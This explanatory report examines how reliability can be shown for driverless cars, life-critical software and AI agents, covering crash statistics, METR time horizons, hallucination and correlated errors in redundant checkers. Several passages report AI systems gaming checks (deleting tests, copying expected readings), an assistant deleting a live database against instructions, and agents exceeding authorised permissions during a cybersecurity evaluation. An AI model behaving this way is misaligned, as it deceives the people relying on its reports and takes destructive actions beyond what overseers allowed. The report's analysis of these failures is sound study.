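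One of the 78 also shows how a count of deaths could miss a death. A Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 and stopped in a lane just past the ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers had only back pain. If they had died, Waymo would have left the crash out of its comparison with human drivers, because nothing touched the taxi.

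How much more driving is needed to show that the cars are safe enough depends on their true death rate. The table gives the distance they would have to drive for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that this rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 250 million |
| 50% | About 760 million |
| 20% | Over 5 billion |

### An older argument from software engineering

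Engineers debated this question about ordinary software long before driverless cars. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the failure rates aviation demands. They also rejected extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, because the estimate would have to extend far beyond the data, where nothing guarantees that the trend holds.

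Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If you start with no idea how reliable a program is, and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *s* hours is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). So a thousand hours without a failure give you a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, but only an even chance of surviving another thousand.

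The same statistics apply to learned systems, because they depend only on how the software behaves in testing, not on how it works inside. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that an engineer might also have good reasons for confidence before testing began, such as a very simple design or a proof that the code meets its specification. A neural network with millions of parameters and no written specification offers much less evidence of this kind.

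A driverless car, however, has a far easier target. Matching human drivers means about one death per three million hours, and a large fleet can drive enough hours to test that. Engineers can also measure how close a car came to hitting something, which gives them more information than knowing only whether a program worked or crashed. So a taxi fleet could eventually show that it matches human drivers, even though testing can't show that a learned autopilot fails only once per billion hours.

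Prior confidence matters even for the easier target. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it is driven, and that the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds.

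Suppose that a car's death rate is either equal to the human rate or a tenth of it. Every 100 million miles without a death then multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about three. An engineer who began 90% sure of the lower rate would be 95% sure after about 70 million miles without a death. Someone who began at 50% would need 270 million miles to become that sure, and a sceptic who began at 10% would need nearly 480 million. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the same record is long enough.

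Nearly all confidence that a system meets the aviation target has to come from what was known before testing. If an engineer is 90% sure that a system meets the billion-hour target, and thinks that otherwise it fails a hundred times as often as the target allows, a million hours without a failure would raise that confidence only to about 91%.

### What survives a software update

All these calculations assume that every mile tests the same system. Waymo's total covers many software releases and more than one generation of car. The company defends pooling them by arguing that smaller groups have less statistical power, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so much. Both points are true, but a passenger's risk depends on the current software, which accounts for only part of the total.

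The rarer a harm is, the longer it takes to notice that a software update has made it more common. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week and have two or three injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that rate, about a month of driving would probably be enough to tell the change from chance. If the cars' death rate had matched that of human drivers and an update doubled it, the same test would take more than four years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

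Discarding the old record after every change would be too strict, because a developer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and see where they act differently. Suppose they differ on one mile in a thousand. The old record still covers the other 999, and the update could double the injury rate only if at least one changed mile in about 1,500 ended in an injury. By the rule of three, 4,500 injury-free miles in the situations where the versions differ would rule that out. Covering that many such miles in ordinary driving would take 4.5 million miles.

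Comparing two versions of a system on recorded scenes works only if the recordings include situations where its behavior changed. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions an edit affects. Retraining a network can alter all its parameters at once, so the two versions may agree on every recorded scene and still behave differently at a kind of junction missing from the recordings. A comparison would have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault, which also came with an update, only if the test set had included enough stopped buses.

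A company's history of updates is also evidence, though more about its methods than about any one version. After 60 updates without a serious new fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of bad updates. One bad update among the 60 raises that limit to about 8%, which would mean about one bad release a year for a company that updates its cars monthly.

### Counting milder failures

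The easiest way to shorten the wait is to count something more common than deaths. Within days of Kalra and Paddock's report, the safety consultant Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. On that reasoning, a driverless car that crashes as rarely as people do should kill as rarely, and about a million miles would be enough to check its crash rate. Thomas (2016), in a reply with the same title, said that the million miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions as human driving.

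Waymo's statistics rely on the same idea, using serious injuries as the nearest substitute for deaths. This substitute is useful because speed and the angle of impact largely determine how badly people get hurt, whoever is driving, and because 58 expected serious crashes give a much firmer comparison than three expected deaths.

But the ratio of deaths to crashes can change when the driver does, and there is some evidence of this in Waymo's record. If deaths had fallen by 95%, like serious injuries, the expected number by June would have been about 0.17. Two people died, and the chance of two or more deaths at that average is only around 1%. The likely reason is that careful driving prevents crashes the car can influence, but the car can still be involved when somebody else drives into a queue of traffic at high speed. This calculation is rough because it uses very few events and a national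 death rate, but I would not assume that deaths fell by 95% because serious injuries did.

### Making danger common in simulation

A developer can also cause more failures during testing by making the traffic more dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to attack the car under test when it is most vulnerable. They cut the uneventful stretches out of the training data. Their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary driving.

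The result is still an estimate of the normal crash rate, because each simulated crash counts for less. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in a million miles and one in ten leads to a crash. In normal traffic, the car then crashes once in ten million miles. If the simulator stages a cut-in every 100 miles, 10,000 times as often as usual, the car crashes every 1,000 miles. Counting each of those crashes as one ten-thousandth of a crash gives the normal rate with one ten-thousandth of the driving. At that ratio, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would become 27,500.

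The weights are accurate only if the model of traffic used to calculate them is accurate. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the simulator's designers assumed, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is ten times too low. A situation that nobody put in the simulator, such as a mattress on the road, adds nothing to the estimate however many miles the car drives in simulation. A company with a large fleet can check whether its simulator predicts the right number of minor crashes before using it to estimate deaths. A company that has not launched yet needs the simulator most but has much less data to check it against.

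### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, many engineers favour a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover but doesn't prescribe a number of test miles. The developer has to state each claim, give the evidence for it, have someone independent assess the argument, and keep checking that its assumptions hold once the system is in use.

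Waymo makes its release decisions in roughly this way. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets a criterion for each and tests every new version against those criteria to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". It then uses crash statistics to check that process after release. This order seems right, because the statistics can't exist before release. A written argument also lets critics challenge specific claims. If the argument assumes that cars recognise cones reliably, a car that drives into a lane closed with cones is evidence against that assumption.

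People who want to release a product may overlook hazards when they write its safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to use. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

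Even an honest safety argument can be wrong, and when it claims a very low failure rate, the chance of error matters more than the claimed rate. Suppose an argument concludes that a system fails once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and the system fails once in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one failure in ten million hours, a hundred times the claimed rate. Reducing the chance of a flaw would do far more good than refining the calculation.

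### Proving that a network behaves

Formal verification uses software to prove mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a stated range, rather than for a sample of them. The proof covers even inputs that would never come up in testing. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for a prototype system that advises drones on avoiding other aircraft. Its networks had only 300 artificial neurons each and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that one of the networks advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

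The method works only if somebody can write down the property to be proved. "Approaching from the left" is a simple condition on an angle, but a network that recognises pedestrians has no such specification. Researchers who verify image networks therefore tend to prove something narrower, such as that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the photographs.

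Another approach is to leave the network unproved and prove something about the rules that limit it. Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, did so in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another, their minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time *ρ* to react, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If these assumptions hold, the car behind can't hit the one in front as long as it keeps this distance and brakes as the rule requires when the gap becomes too short.

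With both cars at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), a half-second reaction, and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8, all in metres per second squared, the distance is about 26 metres. If ice halves the braking the car can count on, the distance rises to about 58 metres. The proof that 26 metres is safe assumes dry-road braking, so it doesn't apply to a car on ice. The proof also assumes that the speeds and positions are correct, but these come from the learned perception, which nobody could verify. Better theorem-proving software will make such proofs easier to produce, but someone still has to measure how often their assumptions are false on real roads, and for rare cases that will take as many miles of driving as before.

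## Do AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

General-purpose AI agents do many jobs, unlike driverless cars, and their failures can be harder to recognise than a crash. A single task can take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this makes language models unreliable at anything long. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and nothing repairs mistakes, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

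| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun applied the formula to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Taken literally, it implies that longer answers are less likely to be right. But models now write many thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better when they write more. To be right 90% of the time after 10,000 tokens, a model that never recovered from a mistake could make only about one mistake per 95,000 tokens.

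The likelier explanation is that models notice and correct some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step and corrects a share *d* of its mistakes before they matter. Its success rate per step is then 1 − *e*(1 − *d*). An agent that makes a mistake once in 100 steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps and corrects none. Over 100 steps, these corrections raise the first agent's chance of success from 37% to 90%. Developers can also add outside checks, such as having several copies of a model vote on each step.

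Repair works best where mistakes are visible and reversible. A programming agent gets an error message and can restore the old file, though not always. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that gives a patient the wrong drug can't undo the dose, so it has to catch the mistake before it acts.

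Mathematics offers an example of an error compounding and then being repaired. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A day is quick for finding a mistake in a proof, but a mistake in an anaesthetic dose has to be caught much sooner.

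### Fifteen models, five attempts each

We can't use the compounding formula to tell whether better models have become more reliable, because both *e* and *d* may have changed. Rabanser and colleagues tested this directly on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

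Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and had a language model search the records for broken rules. They then calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change across model generations |
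|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Already high for tool failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | Confidence matches success better, but separates failures better only on τ-bench |
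| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does | Far fewer broken rules in recent models |

Overall reliability rose only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways. Most agents coped well when a tool stopped responding, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

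An agent's outcome consistency can stay flat even when its success rate, which users care about most, improves greatly. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², so it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improved from 10% to 90% success on every task would score 0.64 both before and after, although it would fail one-ninth as often.

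The overall score also leaves out safety, where recent models improved a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it for a good reason, since an average could hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs. But their main finding of small gains in reliability covers only three of their four dimensions as a result.

The study tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another scaffold might change the results. The model used to judge rule violations can make mistakes. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, which may make the agents look more consistent than in normal use. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its results don't cover the generation that followed.

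One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need separate attention. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. The objection is stronger than they allow when it comes to consistency. By their formula, an agent with 99% average accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, so an agent accurate enough for safety-critical work would be consistent almost automatically.

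High accuracy doesn't guarantee the other properties. An agent could succeed on 99% of a benchmark's tasks and do much worse when the instructions are reworded, or fail on the remaining 1% with complete confidence. Its few failures could also cause far more damage than the many failures of a less accurate agent.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

To make progress in capability easier to compare, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt each task several times. It fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

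GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. In six months, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, but the 80% horizon grew less than threefold.

That difference suggests that capability grew faster than reliability, but METR's method may account for some of it. Occasional failures on easy tasks make METR's fitted curve much flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a pass, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. METR also enlarged its set of tasks between the two models, so the comparison is not exact.

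The longest horizons are especially uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of them and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

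An AI agent can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% time horizon and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts in a row would all succeed on only one task in 64.

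Opus 4.6 was more erratic on the hardest tasks. Cotra reports that it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. A researcher who can run the agent several times and keep the best result benefits from all 14, but only the four reliable ones would count in work like landing an aircraft, where the first attempt has to succeed.

### From 50% to 99%

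METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and its reasons show how far these tests are from safety-critical standards. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of one length without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time at that length. METR had 228 tasks in total, ranging from a second to more than 20 hours. The extra tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. One broken task in a hundred could make a perfect agent appear to fail 1% of the time.

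One can still extrapolate from the existing data, but the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Toby Ord originally suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, much like LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets that chance change. The probability of getting through a task of length *t* is

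exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

where *λ* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If it is below 1, failures concentrate early. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts Hamilton's finding that *k* was below 1 for every model, and clustered around 0.6.

To get from the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon, one sets the formula equal to each probability and divides. The ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon is

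(ln(1/0.99) / ln 2)^(1/*k*) ≈ 0.0145^(1/*k*)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a constant failure rate, its 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 16 hours, or about 14 minutes. If *k* is 0.6 instead, more of the failures happen early, so even a short task carries some risk and the 99% horizon is only about 50 seconds.

METR instead uses a log-logistic curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. Ord writes that this curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, so it would be about 17 minutes in the example. The gap isn't that large for every model. METR's two fits for Opus 4.6 imply 99% horizons of roughly 19 seconds and 8 seconds.

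The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. METR found that the two curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. The curves agree at task lengths with many data points but differ for short tasks, where a 99% horizon has to fall.

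METR's tests weren't designed to measure the failure rates that matter in safety-critical work, for people or for machines, so these numbers don't show what agents can do in a given job. Hamilton's *k* for people was about 0.37, which would give a person with the same 16-hour horizon a 99% horizon of about 0.6 seconds. That can't be right for a competent professional. The tests may include broken tasks, unclear instructions and people who gave up.

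The low *k* is also only weak evidence that agents correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent lacks some skill and fails immediately on every task that needs it, but never fails at anything else. Its success rate would hardly fall with task length, so the fitted *k* would be low even though the agent never corrected anything. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which fits this explanation fairly well.

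### How much does a longer horizon help?

If the Weibull curve is roughly right, we can use it to estimate how reliability grows with capability. When the task length *t* is much shorter than the 50% horizon *h*, the failure rate is about 0.69 × (*t*/*h*)ᵏ. With *k* = 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts failures on a short task by about a third. Cutting them tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, requires a horizon about 46 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings.

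*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Another nine of reliability would take about two years at the faster pace and a little over three at the slower one. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would take only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace.

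This calculation assumes that *k* stays the same as models improve. Ord notes that it has changed little so far, and that nearly all the progress has come from a larger *λ*. METR likewise expects the 99% horizon to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent that improves along this curve becomes more reliable as it becomes more capable, but slowly compared with the growth in the length of task it can sometimes finish.

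The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

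Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A high-reliability horizon could stay at a couple of minutes for a long time and then jump to half an hour after a small improvement in ability.

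### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests were used.

OpenAI's data on its own researchers show a similar gap. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026, agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The failure rate on the shorter tasks therefore fell from 77% to 54%, or about 0.15 of a nine in seven months. Some of that improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

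*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam uses a frontier estimate of 26.7 hours for September, and his ratios for that estimate imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

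Some of that difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. A researcher may give an agent an idea that turns out to be impossible, or explain it badly, and a human assistant would fail at some of those tasks too. But real work includes such requests, so a hospital or a power company would also need an agent that recognises when a request makes no sense.

METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is safety-critical, but both lack the quick, automatic feedback that reinforcement learning has relied on in coding and mathematics. The results suggest that reliability gained in those fields doesn't automatically transfer to work that depends on judgement.

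### Guessing instead of admitting doubt

An agent that sometimes fails is much safer if it can tell when it is likely to fail. But language models are known for stating false things confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave an influential explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Part of the problem begins in the initial training on text. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, have no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training. The argument is closely related to Turing and Good's method, which can be used to estimate how many situations a fleet of cars has not yet encountered.

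A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than saying "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by benchmark scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

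Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 75% confident would lose 1.5 points on average by answering. For a drug dose, someone might set the threshold at 99.9%, where one mistake cancels 999 correct answers.

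OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The newer model was slightly worse on accuracy, the usual measure, but made about a third as many errors.

Models have since improved in one respect, calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found it noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models, meaning that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it succeeds closer to 80% of the time. They suspect that developers now train for this but can't confirm it, because the companies keep their methods secret. Some of the earlier overconfidence also came from wrong answer keys, which make an agent look overconfident when it correctly solves a task with high confidence.

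Calibration alone doesn't let a person decide which answers to check. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and reports 90% confidence every time. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital that can send only 20 of those tasks to a doctor has to pick them at random. About eight of the ten errors will get through. If the agent were less confident on exactly the tasks it got wrong, the doctor would see all ten. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. It improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse at it than their predecessors.

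Better discrimination might matter more for replacing a person than a few extra points of accuracy, because an operator could give the agent the cases it can handle and leave the rest to people. GAIA's tasks are the more open-ended of the two sets, so its results are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

### Cheating as a failure of reliability

An agent can also report success without having done the task. It might delete the tests when told to make a program pass them, or copy the expected readings into the report when told to calibrate a sensor. This is the same reward gaming that led simulated cars to drive round a stop line in Tartu. The agent may well have been capable of doing the task, but the person relying on it is left with a program or sensor that doesn't work.

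Cheating can make an agent look more reliable than it is. METR therefore uses software and human reviewers to check its test runs for cheating, and changes the scores where necessary. Otherwise, a model that was better at finding loopholes would appear to have a longer time horizon.

Even rare cheating would be a serious problem in unsupervised safety-critical work. An agent that cheated in 1% of its runs would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. The true rate is also hard to measure, because a test for cheating has to give the agent a reason to cheat. The agent may cheat less in everyday work, where it has little reason to, and more in situations the test doesn't resemble.

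OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement between two of the company's models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company then built a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

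A fall from 48% to zero is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, but if OpenAI ran 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI also built the test around a failure it already knew about. Waymo's June update similarly targeted a known problem, cars entering closed freeway lanes, and its cars later entered them again.

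## Can checks, redundancy and supervision make up for an unreliable model?

Agents still fail too often to do safety-critical work alone, but a system can be more reliable than its parts. Engineers usually achieve this by adding spare parts and comparing their results. Suppose that three checkers examine the same drug order, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

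3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, which is one and a half nines better than a single checker. Training compute is far more expensive by comparison, since one nine takes 100 times as much compute even at an exponent of 0.5.

Now suppose that all the checkers share a tenth of their errors. They then fail together on 0.1% of orders, and voting cannot correct those failures.

| Checkers | Majority error, independent | Majority error, a tenth shared |
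|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

If a model makes errors 1% of the time and its checkers share a tenth of those errors, even a thousand checkers would not get the error rate below 0.1%. Redundancy can then add at most one nine of reliability. Adding three nines requires that no more than one error in a thousand is shared.

When one defect makes several supposedly separate parts fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience that these failures are a significant reason why safety systems in power plants are unavailable. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two units that measured its position and movement, with identical hardware and software. Both failed at once, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.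 ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the units' software. The second unit would have helped if a part had broken in the first, but it had the same software errors.

### Programs written separately

Having different people write each copy should help, because they are less likely to make identical mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

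Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student overlooked an arrangement in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might still help, but that calculations assuming independence overstate how much.

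*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It tested 48 programs written with different agents, models and programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

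Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The rest averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably failed on the same cases. The most common fault was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting removed nearly all the faults that only one program had, but it couldn't help when two programs in a group shared the circle fault.

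Even a little dependence between redundant programs matters at aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. If two independent programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the standard. If one in a thousand of each program's failures is shared with the other, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the standard allows. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

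### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models train on much of the same text, which is another reason to expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

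Agreement on wrong answers may overstate the problem, though. Many questions have one tempting wrong option, so even people with nothing in common would often choose it. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. That would affect the most accurate models most.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting improves reliability. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and discarded programs that failed basic tests. On average, a single program was 88% reliable, and a majority vote of five was 91% reliable. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures also overlapped more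 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is a bad sign for safety-critical work, where a second opinion matters most in unusual situations.

Adding checkers can make a system worse if weaker models outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%. If the best model voted with two as weak as the worst, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 77% of the time.

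Choosing models that differ more helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested groups of five, drawn from 38 models, on ten benchmarks. The majority answer was wrong on 12.7% of questions for ordinary groups. It was wrong on 11.4% for groups of similar accuracy whose models were chosen because they produce text in different ways. That is an improvement of about a twentieth of a nine, where one nine is a tenfold reduction in errors.

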